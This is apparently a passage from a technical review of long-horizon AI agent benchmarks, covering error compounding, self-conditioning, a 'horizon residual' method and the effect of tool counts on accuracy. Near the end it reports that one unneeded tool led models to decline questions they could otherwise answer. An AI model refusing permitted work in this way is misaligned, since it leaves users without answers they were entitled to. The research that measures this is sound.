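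Allowing the agent more steps did not reliably improve its score. In a separate test on Mystery Grid, GLM-4.5's score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In the genetics environment, it did best with 25 steps, the smallest allowance. Luo and colleagues report better results when the harness cleared the history as it approached the context limit and had the agent reread its own notes. This suggests that part of the difficulty of a long run came from the accumulated text.

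### Sokoban beyond 25 moves

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares. It suits tests of long-horizon planning because a solver can find the smallest number of moves each puzzle needs. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) used simplified puzzles to test planning over many moves with less dependence on remembering a complicated board. It tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Their performance declined consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves.

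This measures length more cleanly than most of the other experiments do, because all 25 moves are required and a model's retries can't add to the count. But the models wrote each solution in a single pass, as in HORIZON's robot tasks. An agent that saw the Sokoban board after every push could notice a mistake and often correct it, unless it had pushed a box into a corner. Monti and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated in the written solutions with no chance of recovery.

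They also gave the models tools that could read, check and solve problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems. The tools brought only modest improvements. A solver does the searching itself, so a correct description of the puzzle should have removed the difficulty if the only difficulty was searching many moves ahead. Monti and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble counting characters and keeping track of a long but simple state. A model that miscounts the squares in a corridor will fail more often in longer corridors, even if its strategy is right.

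### Length compared with state tracking

Wang and Li argue that the number of actions leaves out much of what makes household tasks hard for agents. They propose the task-state horizon, which has three parts. The first is how long the agent has to remember a fact, counted in steps along the shortest solution from learning it to the last decision that depends on it. The second is the number of actions needed to uncover a hidden fact, such as opening a cupboard and moving a box inside it. The third is the number of relevant facts that outside events change along the way, for example when a lipstick is moved to another drawer while the agent is busy elsewhere.

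Wang and Li's benchmark has 84 scenes. Each appears once undisturbed and six times with a different disturbance each time, making 588 episodes and 8,820 runs across the 15 models. GPT-5.5 was the strongest, succeeding in 78.4% of the tabletop episodes and 82.5% of the indoor ones. They then examined what distinguished hard scenes from easy ones. The length of the shortest solution and the number of subgoals correlated only moderately with success. On tabletop tasks, success had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of attempted actions that were possible at the time. On indoor tasks, it had a correlation of −0.71 with the share of actions that repeated earlier ones.

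Wang and Li conclude that state-tracking measures are more closely associated with success than length is. But these measures describe how the agents behaved rather than what the tasks demanded. A failing agent tends to repeat itself whatever the cause, so a strong correlation is almost to be expected. A fair comparison would set the length of the shortest solution against the three parts of the task-state horizon, since a designer can calculate all of these before any agent runs. Wang and Li's correlations don't include those three parts.

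The correlation with length may also be weak because the scenes don't differ much in length. Their shortest solutions average 21.7 actions, with a standard deviation of 5.4, and a narrow range can weaken a correlation. A benchmark with solutions from 5 to 200 actions might well show a strong effect.

Scenes of equal length still differed in difficulty. Seven of the cosmetics scenes had a shortest solution of 30 actions and 20 subgoals, but each scene's average success over all models and conditions ranged from 4.8% to 20.0%. Each average covers 105 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole range.

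The disturbances are better evidence about state tracking, because Wang and Li introduced them deliberately and compared each with the undisturbed version of the same scene. Hiding a relevant object during the run lowered success by 10.4 percentage points on tabletop tasks and 4.4 points on indoor ones. None of the other disturbances, which included failed actions and objects moved to the wrong place, lowered it by more than 4.3 points. However, the agent has to take extra actions to uncover a hidden object and put it back, so hiding an object makes the task longer as well as harder to track.

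## Longer tasks: harder steps or more chances to fail

An agent can fail more often on longer tasks even if the steps are no harder. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and in many tasks one mistake is enough to fail. A simple formula predicts how fast the success rate should fall for this reason alone. If an agent's success rate falls faster than that, something else is also going wrong.

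### The compounding formula

Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability p. To finish two steps it has to succeed twice, which has probability p × p, and to finish n steps it has to succeed n times:

P(success on n steps) = pⁿ

To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set pⁿ equal to s and take the logarithm of both sides. This gives n × log p = log s, so:

n = log s / log p

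An agent that succeeds at each step with probability p = 0.99 and has to complete the whole task half the time (s = 0.5) can manage ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. At p = 0.999, it can manage about 693. If the agent with p = 0.99 has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the limit drops from 69 steps to about 22.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the 50% length about ten times longer.

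By the same arithmetic, task length can keep doubling, as METR's time horizon has, while the gains in step accuracy shrink. To succeed half the time on tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, an agent needs a success rate per step of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Applying this to METR's results assumes that every hour of human work contains the same number of equally hard steps, which METR's measure doesn't guarantee.

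### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, that success at one step is independent of success at the others, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Real tasks violate all three assumptions, sometimes in ways that help the agent.

If steps differ in difficulty, the chance of finishing is the product of their separate success probabilities, and using the average probability as p in pⁿ overestimates it. For example, nine steps at 99% and one at 50% average 94.1%, which would predict 54% success over ten steps, but the true product is 46%. A single hard step can therefore account for much of the failure on a long task. If a task gets harder towards the end, success will fall faster than pⁿ calculated with the value of p from the early steps.

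Independence fails when some tasks suit an agent better than others. For example, an agent might make no mistakes on half of its tasks and get 98% of steps right on the other half. It gets 99% of steps right on average, so the formula predicts success on 0.7% of tasks with 500 steps, but the agent succeeds on about half of them. Independence can also fail within a run, when one mistake makes the next more likely.

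Recovery from mistakes has the largest effect on these numbers. If an agent with p = 0.99 notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm, its effective success rate per step is 99.9%, the same as that of an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. Its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693.

Even rough data can rule out a constant p. In Mittal's hidden chains of nodes, GPT-4o-mini succeeded all 15 times at four steps and 20% of the time at eight. A constant p that gave 20% at eight steps would give only 45% at four, which would make 15 successes in a row extremely unlikely. HORIZON's robot tasks also don't fit a constant p. With its 92.6% success rate on each of four independent tasks, GPT-5-mini would complete all four 74% of the time, but it scored 7.4% at the fourth level. In both cases something made the later or longer work harder, but we can't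 tell what from the curves alone.

### Planted errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or prior knowledge. The model received a dictionary that gave each of many five-letter English words a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. Because the user's words supplied the plan, any failure was a failure to carry it out.

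The tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer directly without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, a constant accuracy per turn would have to be below about 95.5% to produce that result, so the model must have become less accurate after its nearly perfect start.

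To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the chat history with artificial ones, chose what share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model had added the new number correctly to the previous total, so a wrong total inherited from the history didn't count against it.

Even with an error-free history, the models in the two families were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so some of the decline came from the length of the history. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, even though the history's length and format stayed the same. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They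 suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

However, self-conditioning can't explain the fall below 50% in the original test. That score counts only runs with no mistakes so far, so their histories contain no errors for the model to imitate. Some other effect, such as the growing length of the history, must have lowered accuracy in the runs that were still perfect. Self-conditioning matters when an agent can still do useful work after a mistake, or when it needs to repair the damage.

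Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when all their earlier answers were planted errors. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer rather than just a likely continuation. The test also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn afresh and didn't refer to previous answers in their new reasoning. Removing old history also helped models without reasoning training, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

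Reasoning also let models do far more additions in one turn. Without it, even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 9,750 steps. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

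Keeping a running sum is much simpler than most agent work. It has one correct plan and few possible actions, and the model can't go back and correct a total. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also report self-conditioning in agent benchmarks such as WebShop, where agents shop in a simulated online store, but the running-sum experiment gives clearer evidence because planting errors changed only the content of the history.

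### Predicting a whole run from its stages

Peng, Lyu and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking the Residual*, a position paper from July 2026, that researchers shouldn't report a special long-horizon weakness until they have worked out how much failure to expect without one. They distinguish three reasons why success can fall as tasks get longer.

The formula describes error compounding, in which longer tasks fail more often because more stages have to succeed, though the stages are no harder. A designer can account for this by testing each stage separately and multiplying the success rates.

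Longer tasks can be harder because their individual stages are harder. One remedy is to build long tasks from stages of matched difficulty. *LADDER* (2026), a robot benchmark, partly does this with tasks in which a robot puts between one and ten objects in their places. Longer tasks have more objects, but the objects stay the same size, so each is about as easy to grasp. The time allowed also grows with the number of objects. A crowded table may still make it harder to find the right object.

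History dependence means that what the agent has already done makes later stages harder. The cause may be the growing text, earlier mistakes or a changed environment. A designer can detect it by comparing runs that keep their history with runs whose history has been cleared, shortened or repaired. Froger and colleagues did this with sequences of unrelated tasks, so a wrong answer to one task couldn't make the next unsolvable. The sequences also weren't built to reward learning from one task to the next. Such learning would have hidden any harm from staying in the same session.

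Peng and colleagues combine these ideas in a comparison. The designer divides a task into stages that each have a clear test of success, such as finding a bug, changing the data model, updating the interface and passing the final tests. The number of such stages is the task's work exposure. The designer then starts the agent at each stage from a prepared checkpoint, with all the earlier stages correctly completed, and measures its success rate there, q. Multiplying these rates gives the product baseline:

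P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

An agent that passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 80% of the time should complete both 72% of the time. Finally, the designer lets the same agent, with the same harness, attempt the whole task without interruption. The horizon residual compares the two results:

Residual = log (P(expected) / P(observed))

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A positive residual means the agent did worse on the whole task than its stage results predicted, and a negative one means it did better, perhaps because it recovered from mistakes or learned something useful along the way.

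In the worked example, an agent must make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when tested separately. The product baseline is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, about a quarter as often as predicted, the residual is log(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41 nats. A 41% success rate would give a residual of zero, although it is only about half the success rate for a single repair.

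If the designer can also check the stages during the uninterrupted run, the residual splits into one term per stage. Let r be the success rate at a stage in those runs, counting only runs that passed every earlier stage. Each term is log (q / r), and the terms add up to the whole residual. Peng and colleagues give 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 as possible terms for the four repairs. Converting these back into success rates shows where the agent did worse:

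| Repair | Tested separately | Within the whole run | Term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| Second | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Third | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The fault may have started before the third repair, even though that repair has the largest term and is the natural place to investigate. An agent could make a careless change during the first repair that passes the first test and causes a problem only when the third repair uses the same code.

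### How uncertain the residual is

The residual becomes very uncertain when success is rare. Suppose each stage's observed success rate, q, comes from m independent trials, and the whole task's observed success rate, P, comes from m₀. The residual's variance is then roughly the sum of (1 − q) / (m × q) over the stages, plus (1 − P) / (m₀ × P).

Suppose the designer in the four-repair example makes 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the whole task. The four repairs together contribute 0.02 to the variance and the whole task contributes 0.18, so the standard error is about 0.45 and the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 2.3 nats. The true success rate on the whole task could therefore be from about three-fifths to a tenth of the prediction. More attempts at the single repairs would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five successes on the whole task.

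If the agent never completes the whole task, the residual is infinite. Tasks that the agent almost always fails are therefore of little use for finding out why it fails, and Peng and colleagues recommend choosing tasks for which the prediction is not close to zero.

Estimates for single stages also soon have little data behind them. At the rates in the table, about 33 of 50 runs would get past the first repair, 16 past the second and 7 past the third, leaving only 7 runs for estimating the success rate of the fourth. The simple variance formula also ignores that stages of the same task tend to be easy or hard together. For published results, Peng and colleagues advise estimating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.

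### What the residual can't establish

A residual measures a mismatch but does not identify its cause. A residual of 1.41 nats could come from distracting text, damaged files, a forgotten goal or a failure to notice mistakes. To tell these causes apart, a designer has to change one factor and measure again, for example by clearing the text while leaving the files as they are. Peng and colleagues add that both the prediction and the observed rate need remeasuring after the change, because clearing the text may also affect the single stages.

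The result also depends on how the designer builds the checkpoints. Starting an agent after the "find the bug" stage may reveal where the bug is, which it would otherwise have to find. Separate attempts may also give it more time or more retries in total. Either would raise the prediction and increase the residual, even if nothing went wrong with the agent's work over the long run.

Checkpoints can also be incompatible with each other. An agent may store customer records in a valid format that differs from the reference solution's, while the checkpoint for the next stage assumes the reference format. Multiplying the two success rates would then combine stages that could never follow each other in a real run. When a task has several valid routes, or an agent can return to an earlier stage, estimating overall success requires simulating the possible paths instead of multiplying the stages'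 success rates.

Peng and colleagues recognise that two reasonable sets of checkpoints could give residuals with opposite signs. They suggest publishing the range and drawing a conclusion only when the sign is the same for every choice the designer declared in advance. They say the case for the method would be substantially weaker if the signs often disagreed, or if evidence showed that the method adds nothing to a simpler comparison between runs with and without a reset.

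Grading errors are another problem. Peng and colleagues cite an audit of programming tests in which a reviewing agent disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from specially written tests, but with 32.4% of those from tests inherited from the original projects. Errors at the higher rate could easily produce or hide a small residual.

The paper reviews nine earlier studies, with no new experiments, and finds that none carried out the complete procedure. Only Sinha and colleagues came close to combining stage results into a prediction for the whole task, using the pⁿ formula on an artificial task. The best evidence from realistic work comes from comparing the same stages done separately and in sequence.

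### Repairing bugs in code the agent has already changed

When comparing an agent's performance on separate stages with its performance on the same stages in sequence, it matters whether the score is an average over stages or the success rate for the whole task, because compounding lowers only the whole-task rate. If an agent solves 60% of bugs separately and its earlier work does not affect its later work, it will also solve 60% of them in a sequence of any length. A fall in the average therefore suggests that earlier work is affecting later work, provided the agent has the same information and resources in both tests.

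*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured both scores using 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects. The bugs were arranged in 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long, and the bugs in each chain affected overlapping parts of the code. In one test, the agent started each bug from code that already contained the original programmers' fixes for all the earlier bugs in the chain. In another, the agent worked through the chain in order and started each bug from the code it had produced so far.

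Across seven models and three ways of managing the agent's context, the agents solved 58.9% of bugs when the earlier repairs were correct and 36.5% when they were the agent's own. Position in the chain had a strong effect:

| Model | Earlier repairs | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Correct | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Agent's own | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
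| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent's own | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct | 60.1% | 63.9% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agent's own | 59.8% | 36.1% | 19.6% |

The agents solved more of the later bugs when they started from correct code, which largely rules out the bugs' own difficulty as the reason for the fall.

The damage appears to have come more from the code than from the conversation history. Agents that also kept the full conversation from earlier bugs solved 36.9%, almost the same as those that started each bug with a fresh conversation. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a file shared with an earlier bug, the agent had usually changed too little when fixing the earlier one. In one chain, the original repair covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A test for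 a later bug then failed even though the agent had made the right change for that bug.

Jin and colleagues also report that in 318 of 663 failures on second and third bugs, the same agent had solved the bug when starting from correct code. They attribute all 318 to the chain, but some would probably have occurred anyway, because an agent that solves a bug 70% of the time can pass one attempt and fail the next by chance. Repeating the test from correct code would show how many failures to expect from chance alone. The difference in average success is stronger evidence because chance failures affect both conditions.

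The whole-chain results look very different. Agents completed 17.0% of chains when they worked from their own earlier repairs, and 20.0% when they started every bug from correct code. Jin and colleagues consider these figures less informative, since one missed bug fails the whole chain, and Peng and colleagues list ChainSWE among the studies that don't combine per-step success rates into a prediction. But the 20.0% is very nearly a product baseline. The agent attempted each bug separately, so its chance of solving all the bugs in a chain is the product of its chances on each one, and the share of chains in which it solved them all estimates that product.

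On those figures, the horizon residual is log(20.0 / 17.0), about 0.16 nats. Success on whole chains fell in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and context management, so the effect is probably real, but it is small compared with the average's fall from 58.9% to 36.5%.

The two results are compatible because most of the harm came after a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 19.6% of third bugs when working from its own repairs and completed 19.0% of whole chains, so almost every third bug it solved was in a chain where it had also solved the other bugs. Once it had failed a bug, it hardly ever solved a later one. An agent whose repairs had all passed so far did nearly as well as the separate tests predicted. Like self-conditioning in the running sum, the damage to the code mattered mainly in runs that had already failed under all-or-nothing scoring.

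ChainSWE also shows why a prediction has to be calculated separately for each task. Multiplying GPT-5.5's three average success rates from correct code gives 33%, but GPT-5.5 solved all the bugs in only 24% of chains under that condition. This is probably because Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved more than half of the bugs from correct code, so many chains may combine two manageable bugs with a hard one. GPT-5.5 solved 23% of whole chains when working from its own repairs, which leaves a residual of 10 percentage points if the prediction is 33%, but only 1 point if it is 24%.

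### Longer software projects

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used larger pieces of work. The benchmark, which Deng and Chen call *EvoClaw* in a post introducing it, divides the development history of seven software projects into 98 milestones that change an average of 27 files each. An agent receives a milestone once it has submitted the ones it depends on, and it works in the same copy of the code throughout. When the milestones are tested separately, the agent starts each one from the original project's code at that point in its history.

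Agents scored above 80% on separate milestones, while the best continuous score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. These scores are all averages over milestones, so compounding alone wouldn't have lowered them.

The score gives partial credit. It combines the share of required new tests that the agent gets to pass (recall) with a measure of how few existing tests it breaks (precision):

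Score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Breaking old features lowers the score sharply. A typical milestone has 17 required tests and more than 6,000 existing ones. An agent that passes all 17 but breaks 170 existing tests, fewer than 3% of them, scores only about 17%. A mistake can also keep lowering the score at later milestones until the agent repairs it. Deng and colleagues found that inherited failures made up a growing share of the problems as projects went on, while agents continued to add new features at a fairly steady rate. The low continuous score therefore partly reflects old, unrepaired mistakes and doesn't directly measure how badly the agents did each new piece of work.

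Keeping the history also had some benefits. In the middle of a project, agents typically needed fewer turns for a milestone than when they did the same milestone on its own, because they had already worked with the code. They needed more turns later, as they spent more effort on old errors.

Deng and colleagues don't use the separate results to predict success on a whole project. Multiplying the scores wouldn't give that prediction, because they include partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean an 80% chance of success. A prediction would need the rate at which agents fully complete each milestone. In the continuous test, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest completion rate, at 13.37% of milestones.

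### Everyday projects and robot tasks

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), published on 1 December, is the newest comparison and covers 32 everyday projects in a simulated world with 70 web applications. The projects involve many applications and can take thousands of steps, and later subtasks depend on earlier decisions, calculated values and files. The strongest model completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, but no agent completed a whole project.

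Finishing none of the 32 projects sounds worse than it is, because compounding alone could produce that result. If each project had only four independent subtasks and an agent had a 38.5% chance of completing each one, it would finish about 2.2% of projects on average and have about an even chance of finishing none of the 32.

The better evidence of a problem with long runs comes from a subset of subtasks that Chua scored by the same criteria alone and inside whole projects. Agents did substantially worse on these subtasks inside whole projects. As in SWE-Milestone, compounding doesn't lower an average over subtasks. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of a run's length from that of a wrong value or faulty file passed on by an earlier subtask. It also compares only subtask scores, with no composed prediction for the whole project.

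The effect of compounding failures alone is easy to calculate for one robot study. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026), a robot control model succeeded in 85.0% of trials of single subtasks, such as uncovering a block. Given one instruction that covered 6 to 18 subtasks, it completed an average of 0.93 in a row. If each subtask had an independent 85% chance of success, the average would be 3.5 in a row for a six-subtask task and 5.4 for an eighteen-subtask task (0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ and so on, up to the length of the task). Compounding alone would therefore leave the robot well short of finishing, but it completed only about a quarter of even the lower prediction.

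The experimenters suspected that the robot had trouble recognising when one subtask was finished and which came next. They added a system called Orchestra to handle these transitions and left the control model unchanged. The average number of subtasks completed in a row rose from 0.93 to 3.60, which suggests that much of the gap between the prediction and the original result came from the transitions rather than the robot's ability to carry out each subtask.

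## Action-space size: how many options matter

The compounding formula takes p, the chance of getting one step right, as given. But p depends partly on the action space, the set of actions open to the agent at a decision point. Designers usually report its size as a single figure, such as the 1,000 to 3,000 actions that WGSR-Bench gives for each decision in combat. That figure can be a poor guide to difficulty, because most of the options may need no thought.

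### Listed, legal, plausible and consequential options

An option is listed if it appears in the menu or tool descriptions the agent receives. It is legal if the environment would carry it out in the current state. It is plausible if a competent agent can't reject it without working out what would happen next. It is consequential if choosing it over the alternatives changes the task's outcome.

Suppose the shop's catalogue grows from ten stocking options to 1,000 while the till still holds 100. If 990 of the options cost more than 100, the agent can rule them out just by checking prices. If one of the remaining ten also has a much better return than the rest, the choice is easy. A catalogue of only ten options is harder to choose from if all ten are affordable and look profitable, because the agent has to work out how each would affect its cash for the rest of the week.

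The screening has to be accurate, though. An agent that wrongly keeps 1% of the 990 unaffordable options adds about ten bad ones to the ten it should consider, which doubles the shortlist.

The test catalogue in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) has 100 made-up tools, which show that a tool can have some of these properties without others. For example, update_event is plausible but not yet legal if the agent hasn't looked up the event's ID. create_event is legal and plausible but wrong if the user wants to change an existing event. Tools for finance or payments are listed but hardly plausible when the job is to search email, and delete_file is consequential whether or not it is plausible. A designer could keep the total at 100 and make the test much harder by replacing the finance tools with near-duplicates of the right one. AgentCE-Bench similarly varies the number of decoys in a fixed pool of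 25 candidates.

### Compound and open-ended actions

Some actions combine several smaller choices. If a commander gives each of ten units one of six orders, there are only 60 unit-order pairs but 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible sets of orders. If the test harness instead collects one order at a time, the same turn becomes ten decisions with six options each. The number of combinations is the same, but the first version appears to have a huge action space and the second a longer horizon. If no unit's order affects which order is best for another, the agent can find the best set by evaluating each of the 60 pairs separately.

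Tool arguments also multiply the number of possible actions. RetailBench has 96 products and five suppliers, which gives 480 product-supplier pairs for a single purchase. If the agent can order between 1 and 100 units, there are 48,000 possible orders.

For free text and shell commands, there is no useful way to count the options. The 95 printable characters on a keyboard can form about 10¹⁹⁸ strings of 100 characters. Nearly all of these are gibberish, many of the rest are equivalent to one another, and doubling the permitted length would square the total without making any task harder. Counting tools is also misleading. An agent whose only tool is a command line can do far more than an agent with MerchantBench's 26 tools, but a ranking of agents or tasks by number of tools would place it at the bottom.

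### Macro-actions: fewer decisions with more options

A macro-action combines several smaller actions into one, so adding macro-actions enlarges the action space and can shorten the horizon. A task that needs 12 steps with 10 basic actions to choose from has 10¹² possible sequences of that length. If adding five macro-actions allows a solution in four steps, the agent can find it among 15⁴ = 50,625 sequences, about a twenty-millionth as many.

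Macro-actions help only if they suit the task. If none of the five helps, the agent still needs 12 steps, and the number of possible sequences rises to 15¹², about 130 times the original trillion. With 15 actions, the count falls below a trillion only if the solution takes ten steps or fewer.

Fewer decisions also leave fewer chances to fail. An agent that gets 95% of its decisions right will get 12 in a row right 54% of the time and four in a row right 81% of the time. Choosing among macro-actions may be harder, but the agent's accuracy could drop to about 86% per decision before the advantage disappeared. The agent does get less feedback, because it sees nothing until the macro-action finishes.

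Chen and colleagues treat a task's horizon as a property of the task and its environment, not of the system attempting it. This definition works only if the action set counts as part of the environment, so the horizons of two benchmarks with different tools aren't directly comparable.

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (accepted at ICML 2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues tested how shortening tasks affects training. They built tasks that followed the same decision rules and required the same kind of reasoning, but differed in how many actions a solution needed. They trained models on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful behaviour more likely. Increasing the number of actions alone made training severely unstable.

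Kim and colleagues attribute the difficulty to exploration and credit assignment. Exploration fails when the agent almost never reaches a success it could learn from. If an agent has an 80% chance of filling each Sudoku cell correctly, independently of the others, it would complete a grid with 20 empty cells in 1.2% of attempts, but a grid with 45 empty cells in only about one in 23,000. Credit assignment means working out which actions led to the result, and it gets harder as the number of actions grows.

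The researchers shortened tasks by giving the agent higher-level actions that bundled several steps and by dividing the goal into subgoals. On Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, these changes made training more stable and improved performance. Agents trained on the shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a model that trained on Sudoku grids with 20 to 30 empty cells and could still solve grids with 45. It adds that the ability did not carry over well to puzzles that needed an unfamiliar solving technique.

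The Sudoku macro-actions differ from the ones in the 12-step example. According to WisPaper, one action could fill three cells instead of one. With nine digits to choose from, that action has 9³ = 729 versions, so filling 45 cells three at a time allows as many combinations as filling them one at a time. The improvement could therefore come from having fewer turns to read back or assign credit to, but not from having fewer possible combinations. The study is also about learning, so it doesn't measure how much a trained agent's performance drops with each extra action.

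Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing can also use macro-actions, which are software tools that do in one call what would take many clicks. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) reports that adding such tools raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps on tasks where few were available. On tasks where many were available, accuracy fell sharply and agents used the tools less. The number of options may have contributed to this drop, but the tasks with more tools were also harder. Isolating the effect of the number of tools requires giving agents the same task with different sets of tools.

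### Adding tools to the same task

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 did this. *HumanMCP* (2026) gave three small, older models 500 requests and asked them to pick the right tool from 10, 50 or 100. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had agents carry out 250 tasks with real tools such as map services and flight searches. Each agent worked first with a minimal set of tools for each task, then with more than 220 tools, and then, if it could read that much text, with more than 550. *TimeART* (2026) gave between 5 and 21 tools for analysing time-series data to two versions of a model, one of which had been trained to use the tools.

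| Test | Model | Smallest set | Middle set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HumanMCP* | GPT-4o-mini | 10 tools: 98.2% | 50: 92.4% | 100: 88.2% |
| *HumanMCP* | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10 tools: 97.8% | 50: 91.9% | 100: 88.6% |
| *HumanMCP* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 tools: 98.4% | 50: 93.6% | 100: 88.2% |
| Lei and colleagues | Claude-4-Sonnet | Minimal: 62.3% | 220+: 62.4% | 550+: 44.2% |
| Lei and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-2507 | Minimal: 44.8% | 220+: 53.2% | 550+: 31.6% |
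| Lei and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Minimal: 27.7% | 220+: 18.9% | Not tested |
| *TimeART* | Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5 tools: 43.5% | 10: 42.1% | 21: 40.3% |
| *TimeART* | Trained model | 5 tools: 48.5% | 10: 53.7% | 21: 57.1% |

Adding tools doesn't always lower the score. In the last two tests the extra tools could be useful, and the trained model in *TimeART* improved with every addition. Lei and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-235B-2507 gained from the middle set because the added tools offered other ways to solve the tasks. Both Qwen3-235B-2507 and Claude-4-Sonnet did much worse with the largest set.

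Some other scores in *MCPVerse* are harder to use. GPT-5 fell from 68.1% with the minimal tools to 23.4% with more than 220, which would be the largest drop in the study, but both the harness and the tool count changed, because in the second condition the model called tools through instructions in the prompt. Two other scores obtained this way, for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are identical to the decimal at every difficulty level despite belonging to different conditions, which looks like a copying error.

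Newer models seem less sensitive to a few irrelevant tools, although the evidence is weaker than the scores suggest. *ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee et al., 2026) turns the steps of mathematics problems into tools and then adds tools taken from other problems. With five extra tools, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.8% for Claude 4.6 and from 99.2% to 99.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stayed at 99.2% for GPT-5. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 57.9% to 55.3%. But GPT-5 could ignore the extra tools because it could do the mathematics without any. It called a tool on only 3.9% of the problems, and it still got 99.0% right when the useful tools were removed.

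*Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks where tools did matter. The models had to investigate software problems with access to system logs, a team chat and a project planner. Removing the logs noticeably lowered accuracy, but removing the chat and planner made no significant difference. With only 25 runs per model in each condition, the study could have missed a small effect from removing the chat and planner.

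Adding one unneeded tool can hurt performance more than adding a hundred. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on 500 questions, with and without one related tool that they didn't need. With the tool, the share of questions they answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though the model called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. The tool's presence seems to have led the models to decline questions they would otherwise have answered. That isn't a planning failure, and with only one tool, the models didn't have too many options to choose from.

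### Finding the right tool and reading the list

When a larger set of tools lowers the score, the agent may have failed to find the right tool, had trouble with the longer text, or had to choose between more courses of action that seemed plausible. Only the last concerns planning.

When the harness searches a larger library and shows the agent only a selection of tools, even an agent that plans well can fail because the search missed the right tool. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that expanding a library from 100 to 500 scientific tools sometimes reduced accuracy, and argues that similar tools crowded the right one out of the search results. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which performance clearly degraded as a library grew from one tool to 11,100.

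An agent that is shown every tool doesn't have to search for the right ones, but it has more to read. In an example from *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), an agent has 58 tools, about four of which are relevant to a typical task. Showing all 58 guarantees a perfect retrieval score, so the score is uninformative, and the descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens. Descriptions of tools for real cloud services can be even longer. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found that descriptions of 120 networking tools took up more than 166,000 tokens for two Qwen models. As the descriptions filled more of the context, the share of runs in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

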